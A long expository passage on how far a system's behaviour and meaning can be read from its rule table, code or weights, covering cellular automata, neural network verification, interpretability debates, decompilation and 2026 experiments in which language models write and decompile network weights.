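A reader can still confirm that a nilpotent rule is nilpotent by computing the table for two steps ahead, then three, and so on until every entry is the same. If the rule is not nilpotent, this search never ends.

Other questions about rule tables can be answered by a general method, including whether an automaton is reversible. An automaton is reversible if no two rows lead to the same next row, so that the present always determines the past. In 1972 Serafino Amoroso and Yale Patt published a procedure that decides this for any one-dimensional table. A later version compares two possible rows from left to right and looks for a way they could differ and still produce the same next row. With an eight-entry table it only has to store the last two cells of each row, which allows 16 combinations, so the search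 is finite. No search is needed for rules 90 and 110. Both tables give 0 for 000 and 111, so a row of all zeros and a row of all ones both become all zeros, and neither rule is reversible.

In two dimensions, a comparison of this kind must track a whole boundary, which can be any length. Kari proved in 1990 that no procedure can decide from the rule table of every two-dimensional automaton whether it is reversible. So how much a reader can learn from a table depends on the question and the shape of the lattice, and the table's size is a poor guide.

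### Computational irreducibility

In the 1980s Stephen Wolfram proposed that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict what they will do much faster than by running them step by step. Rule 90, the hat rule, is an exception. After two classes, a student wears a hat if exactly one of the students two seats away wore one at the start, because the contributions from the student's own seat cancel. The same cancellation happens each time the number of classes doubles. Whether a student wears a hat after 1,024 classes therefore depends only on whether the two students 1,024 seats away wore hats at the start, and we can work it out without computing the 1,023 rows in between.

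Part of Wolfram's claim is a theorem for rule 110. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* notes that the rule's gliders can simulate a universal machine with only a polynomial slowdown. Computer scientists have also proved that some computations cannot be shortened very much by any method. Together these results exclude any general method that skips ahead in rule 110 exponentially faster than running it. They do not exclude smaller speedups, or large ones for particular starting rows.

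Wolfram's broader Principle of Computational Equivalence is a conjecture. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* describes it as an assumption that all nontrivial processes are computations of equal sophistication. Many rules that look complicated have not been proved universal. Wolfram's favourite example of apparent randomness is rule 30, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether finding the *n*th value in its central column always takes at least about *n* computational steps. A rule that looks irreducible may have a shortcut that nobody has found.

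### Limits for neural networks

Questions about a finite feedforward network with ReLU units are decidable. Each unit is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs its total unchanged. For any fixed combination of on and off units, the network reduces to a linear formula. The nine-number network has two hidden units, which allow four combinations, but h2 can never be on while h1 is off. The other three combinations give the three formulas found earlier. A larger network has more combinations, and standard methods can check each one to see whether any input in a given range leads to an output in another given range.

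The difficulty is that the number of combinations can double with every unit. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this question about ranges is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most theorists doubt that one exists. Their proof turns a logical formula into a network. The clause "a or b or not c", for example, becomes 1 − ReLU(c − a − b), which equals 0 if a and b are false and c is true, and 1 for every other combination. Another unit adds up the clause values, and extra units handle inputs between 0 and 1. If there are 200 clauses, the output can reach 200 only if some choice of inputs satisfies them all.

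A reader can recover every clause of such a formula from the weights, so the network is perfectly interpretable. But it is hard to find out whether its output ever reaches 200. As with the Fermat program, someone can know what every part means and still be unable to predict the behaviour.

Worst cases are also a poor guide to particular networks. In the same paper, Katz and colleagues tested their verification program, Reluplex, on 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLU units. Trying all 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units would have been infeasible, but the program ruled out most of them in large groups. It proved several safety properties and found a counterexample to another.

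Recurrent networks feed their activations back into themselves, so they can run for any number of steps. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that such a network can simulate any Turing machine if its activations can have unlimited precision, and that 886 units are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine. The network stores a list of bits in one activation by writing them as a base-4 fraction, with the digit 1 for each 0 and the digit 3 for each 1. The list 1, 0 is then 3/4 + 1/16, or 0.8125. To read the first bit, the network calculates 4 × 0.8125 − 2 = 1.25 and cuts off anything above 1, which leaves 1. To remove that bit, it calculates 4 × 0.8125 − 3 = 0.25, which stands for the list that contains only 0.

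Because such a network can simulate any Turing machine, its halting problem is undecidable. A real computer stores each activation in a fixed number of bits, so a recurrent network of fixed size has finitely many states there, and its halting problem is decidable in principle, as it is for a ring of cells.

Gilpin's translation of automata into networks shows that the results for automata carry over too. In his pattern-matching version, one unit recognises each neighbourhood that leads to a 1. For rule 110 that takes five units:

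| Neighbourhood | Left weight | Centre weight | Right weight | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | 1 | −100 | −1 |
| 101 | 1 | −100 | 1 | −1 |
| 011 | −100 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 010 | −100 | 1 | −100 | 0 |
| 001 | −100 | −100 | 1 | 0 |

Each unit applies ReLU to its total, so it outputs 1 for its own pattern and 0 for the other seven. The sum of the five outputs is the cell's next value. A single step of this network is easy to understand, but repeating it on an endless row runs rule 110, so all of rule 110's undecidable questions apply to the network too. The same mechanical translation works for every rule table, so by Kari's theorem no algorithm can decide from the weights, for every such network, whether all starting rows will end up uniform.

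### Different weights for the same behaviour

Even when a reader can predict everything a network does, its weights may not have a unique interpretation. The most harmless reason is the one described earlier, that rescaling or swapping hidden units leaves the function unchanged. Here is the exclusive-or network after both changes:

| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | ReLU(x1 + x2) | ReLU(3·x1 + 3·x2 − 3) |
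| Second hidden unit | ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | ReLU(x1 + x2) |
| Output | first − 2·second | second − (2/3)·first |

The unit that detects "both" now comes first, and six of the nine stored numbers are different. Any positive factor would work in place of 3. In a layer of 50 units, swaps alone give more than 10⁶⁴ versions.

None of this changes what the units detect. A reader can remove the ambiguity by rescaling all the units in a standard way and sorting them. Some networks have no other ambiguity. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that if a network has one hidden layer of units with a certain S-shaped function, and none of the units are redundant, its behaviour on all inputs determines its weights except for swaps of units and changes of sign.

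Static reading is better than running, however, when two networks agree only on the inputs that somebody has tried. The formula ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) also computes exclusive or for inputs of 0 and 1, but it does so differently, with units that detect "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". Reading the weights would reveal this difference at once, while testing only zeros and ones never would.

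Gilpin's networks for the Game of Life, an automaton on a square grid, also differ in what their units detect. The pattern-matching method needs 140 units, one for each neighbourhood that leads to a live cell, so its network is a list of cases. Gilpin found that seven hidden units are enough if they detect the state of the central cell and the number of its live neighbours. This smaller network contains something close to the rule as people usually state it.

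Training produces such differences even when no one intends them. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of 1s. All 30 were always right. To find the smallest group of hidden units that carried the answer, the researchers copied a group's activations from one run into another and checked whether the second run's output changed to match the first's. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

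### Putnam's argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality* that every ordinary open physical system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them. If he is right, interpreting a system as a particular computation gives no information about it. The philosopher Oron Shagrir says the argument implies that a human and a rock have the same functional organisation.

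The argument depends on relabelling. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) illustrates it with a digital counter and a simple machine of Turing's that cycles through three states, Q1, Q2 and Q3, unless a brake holds it still. With the brake on for the first tick only, the machine goes through Q1, Q1, Q2, Q3, Q1, Q2. An interpreter can label the counter's readings 0, 1 and 4 as Q1, 2 and 5 as Q2, and 3 as Q3. The counter has then gone through the same sequence of states as Turing's machine. A rock can replace the counter, because its surroundings keep changing it and it never returns to the same physical state. The successive rows of any cellular automaton that does not repeat itself could also replace the counter.

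Chalmers (1996) rejected the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* because Putnam's scheme covers only the sequence of states that actually occurred. A system that implements an automaton must also be able to go through the right states under other conditions. If somebody had left the brake on, Turing's machine would have stayed in Q1, but the counter would still have gone to 2 and 3.

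Chalmers found that this requirement was not quite enough. For automata without inputs, a system with a reliable clock and a dial that can be set to different positions can satisfy it too. He therefore proposed describing computations as automata whose states have several parts that affect one another. To implement one, a physical system must have separate parts that correspond to these and affect one another in the same way. A cellular automaton already fits this description, since each cell is a part and the rule table fixes its effect on its neighbours.

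Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a weaker version of Putnam's claim, in which an open system implements only the sequence of states an automaton goes through over a limited period. This may matter for consciousness, Bishop's subject, but it gives very little to someone trying to read the system, because whoever labels the system's states must already know that sequence. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes a related objection, that relabelling a wall's states afterwards does not make the wall produce independent outputs in response to different inputs.

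### Several algorithms in one network

The same dispute has come back in research on neural networks, where experimenters can satisfy Chalmers's demand by intervening. In the exclusive-or network, for example, h1 takes the values 0, 1 and 2 across the four inputs. One interpreter might count both 1 and 2 as true, so that h1 stands for "or". Another might count only 1 as true, so that h1 already stands for exclusive or and the output merely passes it on. Both interpretations fit every normal run.

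Suppose an experimenter now gives the network the inputs 1 and 0, but replaces h1's activation with 2, its value when both inputs are 1. The output becomes 2. On the first interpretation, h1 is still true, so the output should still be true. On the second, h1 has become false, so the output should become false too. If any positive number counts as true, the result favours the first interpretation, "or".

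Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated how often tests of this sort leave only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive or, then looked for every part that could compute it with the rest removed. They found 85 such circuits. Each circuit's units could be consistently labelled as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each one passed every intervention test. Both algorithms passed, in a total of 159 different ways.

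Larger networks allowed more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Exclusive or has only four cases, so it constrains an interpretation only a little, and a richer task may constrain it more. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

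Méloux and colleagues leave open whether it matters that a network can have several explanations. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Having several explanations is also acceptable for predicting or controlling a network, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know which algorithm the network "really" uses.

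*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a result much closer to Putnam's. Researchers often assume that a network's variables are spread over many units, so before intervening they translate the activations into new coordinates, usually allowing only simple translations such as rotations. The paper proves that if any reversible translation is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task, even under interventions. The proof makes further assumptions, mainly that each layer preserves all information about the input, that each layer's activations can produce every possible output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit. Roughly speaking, the translation can then carry out the algorithm itself, by identifying which input produced an activation, computing what the algorithm would have done,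 and mapping the activation to another that leads to that answer.

This has happened in experiments. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. With a flexible enough translation, Sutter and colleagues perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to language models whose weights were still random and which could not do the task. But the match did not hold for test sentences with names that the researchers had not used when fitting the translation.

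That failure supports Geiger, Harding and Icard's answer to the new triviality argument (*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, 2025). They accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the match needs a strange translation, but deny that every such match explains anything. They compare two circuits that decide whether two pairs of objects are both "same" or both "different". One circuit judges each pair and then compares the judgements. The other judges the first pair but never uses that judgement, and calculates the final answer in a single step from all four objects. A translation can still recover a judgement of the second pair from the first judgement and the final answer, so by the formal definition the second circuit implements the algorithm of the first. Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation should also predict what happens with new kinds of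 objects. If a child who can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces does so by judging each pair separately, the child should be able to compare pairs of arrows too.

This is a sensible standard, but it makes the choice of interpretation depend on evidence from new inputs, which a single set of weights can't provide unless someone runs or analyses the network further. Allowing only simple translations doesn't remove every false match either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with one extra unit that registers whether the subject of a sentence is male or female and has no outgoing connections. A translation can mix this unit with a direction in the activations that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Interventions then make it look as if the model chooses between "is" and "are" by gender, which it never does.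 A reader of the weights could expose this illusion immediately, because a unit without outgoing connections cannot affect anything. Real models are more complicated, and the paper reports similar false matches in trained ones, on grammatical agreement and the addition of two-digit numbers.

More modest claims are easier to settle. He and colleagues tested 223 claims about language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and their interventions confirmed 220 of them at a fixed error rate. Most of the claims had the form "some group of at most three components carries this answer". Such a claim does not need a unique explanation, because it can be true even if more than one group carries the answer.

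Another approach is to test whether two networks work alike without explaining how either works. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) does this for networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks from each. Their measure of similarity compares activations and runs from 0 to 1. It was high for networks that shared a solution, averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, and fell to 0.01 between sorting and counting. They could check these scores only because they had chosen each network's algorithm.

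## Systems whose meaning a designer fixed in advance

Ordinary programs, like Sun and Toneva's networks, follow a design that somebody chose. A programmer usually decides what a variable will stand for before the program first runs, but how much of that decision a later reader can recover from the stored text or binary is less obvious. The same question arises for cellular automata and neural networks that people build to a design.

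### Smith's hypothesis

The computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith called the traditional view of intelligent programs the knowledge representation hypothesis. *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis* (Rapaport 2004) reproduces two wordings of it from Smith's doctoral thesis. In one, anything that reasons intelligently about the world must contain "a field of structures, of a roughly linguistic sort" that represent what it knows, and an internal process computes with these structures and reacts only to their shape. In the other, outside observers naturally read the structures as a statement of what the system knows, and the structures help to cause the behaviour that shows this knowledge, whether or not anyone reads them that way.

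The hat program is not intelligent, but its variables have meaning to a reader and also affect what the program does. If `left_hat` is 1, a reader takes this to mean that the left neighbour is wearing a hat, and the same 1 helps to determine `next_hat`. A comment such as `# seat 4 has a hat on` would also have meaning to a reader, but it would have no effect because the computer ignores comments. A random number that breaks ties between moves in a chess program affects the play but doesn't represent anything about chess.

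Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages Volume I*, argued for analysing what symbols stand for separately from the behaviour they cause, and only then relating the two. This helps when reading stored state, because a program's text determines the behaviour much more completely than it determines what the symbols stand for.

Hand-written programs cannot test Smith's hypothesis, because their programmers deliberately put in the structures it describes. A network that learned to behave intelligently would be a fairer test, since nobody would have put those structures there.

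### What names tell a reader

In his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized researchers who give parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL, which he called wishful mnemonics. Mitchell (2021) quotes this complaint in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott's remedy, which *wishful mnemonics* (2023) also discusses, was to call the loop G0034 and then try to persuade somebody that G0034 understands anything.

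A name can even be false without causing an error. Suppose the author of the hat program had confused left with right and written this:

```
right_hat = row[i - 1]
left_hat  = row[i + 1]
next_hat  = (left_hat != right_hat)
```

Both names are now wrong, but the program still gives every student the correct hat because it only checks whether the two values differ. A reader can quickly check the name `left_hat` against the code, but checking UNDERSTAND would require a theory of understanding. That is why McDermott thought much of the apparent understanding came from the name.

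Names do help people, however, and Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, in *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, measured how much. They asked 72 professional C# developers to find mistakes in short functions. Each developer saw some functions with whole words as names, some with abbreviations and some with single letters. One function was supposed to join two lists of the same length, and its mistake was in the line that stores an item from the second list. Here is that line with words and then with letters:

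```
result[index + 1] = second;
e[f + 1] = h;
```

The item should go to position `index + length`. As written, the function joins 1, 2 and 3, 4 into 1, 2, 4, 0.

| Names | Median time to find a mistake in meaning | Median time to find a syntax error |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 84 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Abbreviations | 99 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Letters | 100 seconds | 36 seconds |

On average the developers found 19% more mistakes in meaning per minute when the names were words. Abbreviations were no better than letters. The names made no significant difference to finding syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, which a reader can find without knowing what the code is for. A later experiment with 88 Java developers, *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, found that descriptive names made people about 14% faster at finding mistakes in meaning but had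 no effect on finding syntax errors.

A gain of 19% is fairly modest, but the experiment probably understates what names contribute. A comment above each function described its purpose, so nobody had to work that out from the code's structure alone. In the versions with letters and abbreviations, the comment also gave the original meaning of every variable, and developers spent more time on the comments when the names were uninformative.

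In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced the names in programs and asked several language models to summarise what the code did. With the original names, GPT-4o recognised one program as the game Minesweeper. Without them, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. Its average score for summaries of this kind of code fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and three other models lost between 11 and 20 points. Scores for summaries of programming contest solutions fell much less, from 73.4 to 70.1 for GPT-4o. Contest programs tend to have uninformative names already, and they often use standard algorithms that a reader can recognise from the structure.

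The same researchers also asked the models to predict a program's output, which should not depend on names. Accuracy still fell, from 85.7% to 76.1% on ordinary code and from 85.4% to 71.2% on contest code. The models apparently used the names as a shortcut, perhaps to recall similar programs.

Misleading names in code can be worse than meaningless ones. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, 2026) asked several small models to predict what programs would output. One of the better ones, a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, was right 63.8% of the time with the original names, 64.2% with meaningless names and only 51.8% with misleading ones. An earlier study gave the same tasks to 50 computer science students. Misleading names reduced the beginners' accuracy from 34% to 26%, while the most experienced students improved from 40% to 56%. The groups were small,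 so the improvement may be chance, but it would make sense if experienced programmers had stopped trusting the names and followed the code.

### What is left in a stripped binary

Compilers and related tools routinely carry out McDermott's experiment. A binary can include a table of function names and debugging information that links the machine code to the original lines and variables. Software companies commonly strip both before they release a program. A decompiler translates a binary back into readable code, and *SK2Decompile* (2025) shows how stripping affects the result. Functions that had names such as `deadlock_search` and `change_victim` appear in the decompiled code under placeholders such as `sub_FFB80`, which record only where in memory a function begins.

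For the hat rule, a decompiler might produce something like this:

```
int sub_4011A0(int *a1, int a2) {
    return a1[a2 - 1] != a1[a2 + 1];
}
```

A reader can tell that the function takes a list and a position, compares the entries on either side of that position, and returns 1 if they differ, which is enough to predict its output for any row of hats. But nothing in it mentions hats, students or a classroom, and the same code could also find edges in a row of black and white pixels. In Smith's terms, the code retains everything that causes the behaviour, but only a few relations between numbers remain of what an outside observer would read as a statement about hats.

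The surrounding code sometimes provides more clues to lost names, and *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) describes several ways of guessing them. If a program passes two variables to `strcpy`, a standard function that copies text, a decompiler can name them after their roles as source and destination. Such rules are easy to understand but work poorly in cases nobody anticipated. For other methods, researchers compile the same source code with and without its names, match up the variables, and train a model to predict the missing names. This works only if the training examples resemble the program in question.

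When one of these guesses is right, part of the recovered meaning comes from outside the file, from what the model has learned about how other programmers name similar code. So even when somebody wrote a program by hand, the file doesn't store all of the meaning the designer fixed, and reading that meaning depends partly on knowing what people usually want programs to do.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

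Around 1950 the mathematician John von Neumann designed a cellular automaton in which a pattern of cells can build a copy of itself. It runs on a square grid whose cells have 29 possible states, and each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its four nearest neighbours. The self-reproducing pattern is very large and includes a row of cells that serves as a tape for storing a coded description.

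The book chapter *From Idea to Reality* describes the machine's three parts. A building unit reads a description of a machine from the tape and builds that machine. A copying unit makes a second copy of the tape. A control unit coordinates the other two. According to Pesavento's *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, the building unit sends signals that turn an area of blank cells, piece by piece, into an inert version of the new machine. A final signal then starts it.

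To make the machine reproduce, an engineer would give it a tape that describes its own three units. The building unit makes a second set of units from the description, and the copying unit gives them a copy of the tape so that the offspring can reproduce too.

Without the copying step, the design would run into an infinite regress. If the tape had to describe everything in the offspring, including the offspring's tape, it would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever. Von Neumann avoided this by having the building unit interpret the tape as instructions and the copying unit duplicate its cells without decoding them. An accidental change to the tape would therefore affect what the building unit makes and also pass to later generations. Von Neumann wanted this property because he was looking for machines that could evolve.

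In Newell and Simon's terms, the tape designates a machine because the building unit can act on it. During copying, the same cells are just marks to duplicate. An ordinary computer likewise both runs programs and copies them, and a file manager can copy a program that it cannot run.

The first working version, from 1994, comes with the free simulator Golly. It uses a variant by Renato Nobili that adds three cell states so that signals can cross. Anyone who knows the tape's code can read a tape before the machine starts and work out, cell by cell, what the machine will build.

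As with rule 110, a reader could not learn this from the rule table alone. The code depends on how von Neumann arranged the building unit, so the tape has a definite meaning only in combination with the unit that reads it. A different unit could treat the same tape as the description of some other machine. An automaton that evolved under selection would have no code set by a designer.

The tape lists the new machine's cells and their states, but reading it does not settle what the machine will do. Von Neumann's grid can hold a universal computer, so the halting problem applies here too.

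### Compiling a program into a network

Neural networks can be designed this way too. In *A modular architecture for transparent computation in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Carmantini, beim Graben and colleagues (2016) turned automata into recurrent networks without training. They encoded symbol strings as numbers, as Siegelmann and Sontag had done, and gave each network separate parts for storing the data, operating on it, and choosing the next operation. One of their networks parsed sentences that people misread at first. A reader who knows the encoding can recover the symbols at every step even though the encoding is distributed, so distributed representations are hard to read mainly when the encoding is unknown.

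*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) did something similar for the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token of its input, and each layer reads these lists and adds its output to them. Attention layers move information between the lists by taking weighted averages, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each list separately.

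Tracr is a compiler that produces transformer weights from programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond roughly to these two kinds of layer. A RASP program can compute what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The `select` line picks out, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The `aggregate` line averages `is_x` over the positions picked out. For the input x, a, c, x, this gives:

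| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions averaged | 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr's network for this program uses 14 numbers per position. Twelve hold the input, including one for each possible token and one that is always 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. An MLP layer computes `is_x` from the token numbers. The weights of an attention layer then give equal scores to the current position and all earlier ones, and attention converts these scores into shares that add up to 1. At position 3, each of the first three tokens has a share of a third. The layer multiplies these shares by the `is_x` values, here 1, 0 and 0, and stores the sum, a third, as `frac_prevs`. The network also has an attention layer at the start and an MLP layer at the end that do nothing,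 because Tracr always builds networks from pairs of one attention layer and one MLP layer.

To compile a program, Tracr first makes a graph of the program's operations and works out which values each variable could have. It can do this because the vocabulary and input length are limited. It then translates each operation separately into a ready-made block of weights, arranges the blocks in layers, and gives each variable its own entries in the list of numbers the network keeps for each input position. These entries have labels such as `is_x` until the last stage, when Tracr fills in the weight matrices. The finished weights have no labels, like a stripped binary, but researchers can still consult the compiler's records.

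Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, tried to recover programs from a transformer's weights without those records. They generated many RASP programs, compiled them with Tracr, and trained another model to reverse the compilation. The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it produced behaved the same as the originals. However, it had been trained on many examples from the same compiler, and Tracr's weights have an unusually simple form.

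Even a small amount of training can disturb that form. Tracr's networks are wasteful because each variable has its own numbers, so Lindner and colleagues compressed them. They kept the compiled weights fixed and trained only an additional matrix that squeezed the 14 numbers into fewer. Six were enough to compute the fraction of x's about as well as before. With eight, the compressed network mostly kept separate dimensions for the token x, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. It dropped the other letters, which the task does not need, and stored the positions along overlapping directions. Packing more features into a layer than it has units is called superposition. Lindner and colleagues could identify the overlapping features only because they knew what the original numbers meant.

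The result was worse for a second program, which sorts a list of different numbers. For each number, the program counts how many numbers in the list are no larger, which gives its place in the sorted list, and then moves it there. Tracr's version represents a place as a row of zeros with a single 1, so third place out of four is 0, 0, 1, 0. After compression, the network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers no longer produced the original values. It seems to have switched to storing the place as one number that grows with the position. Someone who relied on the compiler's records would have misread the network, even though the task, the program and nearly all the weights were the same.

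### Networks that language models write

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could write the weights of a working network in a single reply, with no training and no way to run code. One of these networks, with 20,486 weights, scored 517 at Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. A team at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment over three days. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports that three new networks scored 514, 550 and 307.

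The MIT researchers compared their result with a score of 25 for a trained network of the same design. This comparison is weak evidence about whether writing a network is better than training one, because the training was probably poor. In other work, a well-tuned version of the same training method scored about 679 on this game, although that score may not be directly comparable.

To test whether Astra had reproduced a Breakout network it had seen before, Goworek and colleagues asked it for networks for two versions of the game that they had made up, one with left and right swapped and one with the board upside down. These networks averaged 515 on both versions. The network for the normal game scored almost nothing on either, so Astra must have used the rules of each version.

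Astra appears to have planned a strategy first and then translated it into weights. Earlier language models could write the strategy as ordinary code before they could translate it into weights. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a Breakout program in Python that scored 580, but its network scored about 31. Astra's networks score between half and two-thirds as much as its own programs, so for these games a program is still the better way to store a strategy.

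*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested other models on six tasks of this kind, in a sandbox that detected attempts to run the network. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.86 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.83, while DeepSeek v4-flash scored 0. Astra is therefore not the only model with this ability, though few models have it.

Goworek and colleagues then tested whether the strategy could be recovered from the weights. They gave the weights of Astra's Breakout network to Opus 5.5 and, separately, to another copy of Astra, along with the game's rules and source code. Each model had to write a Python program that played the same way. The models were allowed to analyse the weights with Python, but not to run the network, run any of its layers on an input, or simulate the game.

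Both succeeded within about six minutes. In all 49,189 game states that Goworek and colleagues tested, both programs chose the same move as the network. Over 1,000 games, the two programs and the network had exactly the same average score, 502.9. Both models also found the same strategy, which in outline is this:

```
direction = which way the ball is moving
target    = column where the ball will land, after any bounces
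if target is left of the paddle:    move left
if target is right of the paddle:   move right
```

Two units in the first hidden layer track the direction of the ball, and four others predict where it will land. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. The network has no connections from the bricks, so it returns the ball without aiming at them. This matches the plan Astra described when it wrote the network.

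Some of this success could have come from knowledge of Breakout, which would let a model guess a sensible strategy. Goworek and colleagues therefore repeated the task without mentioning a game. Astra and Opus 5.5 worked out that the inputs formed a ten-by-ten grid and again wrote programs that matched the network in every board situation. Opus 5.5 also identified the ball, its trail and the paddle. Unlike the reader of the stripped hat function, it recovered what the numbers stood for, presumably because a ball and a paddle on a small grid suggest a famous game.

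The same two models also decompiled two Breakout networks that played badly, one by Opus 4.5 that scored 1 and one by GPT-5.6 Sol that scored 14, and the decompiled programs reproduced the networks' mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol could decompile Astra's network even though it could not yet write a strong one itself. Goworek and colleagues conclude that reading such weights is at least as easy as writing them.

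The models were only instructed not to run the network, but another agent later checked that neither had done so. Agreement in 49,189 states is not a proof, but the mechanism is simple enough that a hidden exception seems unlikely. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights were nonzero, and only 6 of the 32 units in the first hidden layer did anything. Many of the remaining weights were so large that the second-layer units were always fully on or fully off, so each is easy to write as an "if" statement. Opus 5.5's own Breakout network used smaller weights in the corresponding units, and an exact translation into rules worked only for boards that can occur in a real game.

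### Tasks without a known program

Some people suspect that networks are unreadable because they consist of arithmetic on thousands of numbers. The Breakout network is a counterexample, and so are Tracr's networks. But they are a biased sample of networks. To write one, a designer has to decide what each unit will compute, so an explanation exists before the weights do. Training has no such step, and its products look different:

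| | Breakout network by Astra | Network trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that are not zero | 4% | nearly all |
| Typical size of those weights | 10 | 0.08 |
| Largest weight | 1,000 | below 9 |

A method that works on the left-hand column may fail on the right-hand one. For this reason, Lindner and colleagues say that success on compiled networks is a minimum requirement for an interpretability method, not full validation. Failure on compiled networks counts against a method because the right answer is known.

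Games like Breakout also suit a designer unusually well, because the input is a grid of zeros and ones and a few rules are enough to play well. For contrast, Goworek and colleagues chose handwritten digit recognition, which people do easily but without being able to state the rules they use. Astra again had to write all the weights in one reply, without seeing any of the images.

| Classifier | Test images it recognised |
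|---|---|
| Three networks by Astra | 50% on average |
| Template classifier | 82% |
| Trained network of the same design as Astra's | 97% |

The networks' average accuracy was close to 50%, and guessing would give about 10%, so Astra turned some of its general knowledge of digits into weights. The networks' first layer detected strokes, loops and patches of ink, and the second compared the results with several imagined versions of each digit. The networks recognised between 74% and 86% of the 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of the 9s. When Goworek and colleagues asked for networks that recognise digits turned on their side, average accuracy was again close to 50%, so memory of an existing network does not explain the result.

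The low score suggests that nobody can yet write rules about strokes and loops that capture most of what the trained network has learned. A better readable network may still be possible, since Astra had only three attempts and a designer who could study the images would have an advantage.

The template classifier is easy to read even though its numbers come from data. It compares each image with the average image of each digit, so its stored state is ten pictures that look like blurred digits when displayed. A designer chose this form in advance, and the data only filled it in. The trained network recognises about 15 more images in every hundred, but nobody chose what its hidden units would detect.

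## What analysis of cellular automata has found

A trained digit network may be hard to read just because it has so many weights. Cellular automata help separate the effect of size from other difficulties, because a rule table can fit on one line and still produce behaviour that nobody planned. The proofs described earlier rule out any general method for predicting what a table will do. Researchers have still explained some tables in detail, although they usually had to watch the automaton run first.

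### Langton's lambda

Around 1990 the artificial life researcher Christopher Langton proposed summarising a rule table by a single number, lambda. It is the fraction of table entries that lead to any state other than a chosen "quiescent" state, usually 0. When the only states are 0 and 1, and 0 is quiescent, lambda is the fraction of entries that are 1. Rule 110 has five 1s among its eight entries, so its lambda is 5/8, or 0.625.

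Langton generated random rules with different values of lambda and ran them. *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield, 1993) summarises his results. When lambda is close to 0, rows usually soon stop changing. As lambda rises towards 1/2, the rows tend to settle into short cycles, then to form complicated, long-lasting patterns, and finally to look random. Langton proposed that rules capable of complex computation are most likely to occur near the critical value of lambda, where behaviour changes from ordered to chaotic. If so, a reader could pick out promising rules by counting 1s.

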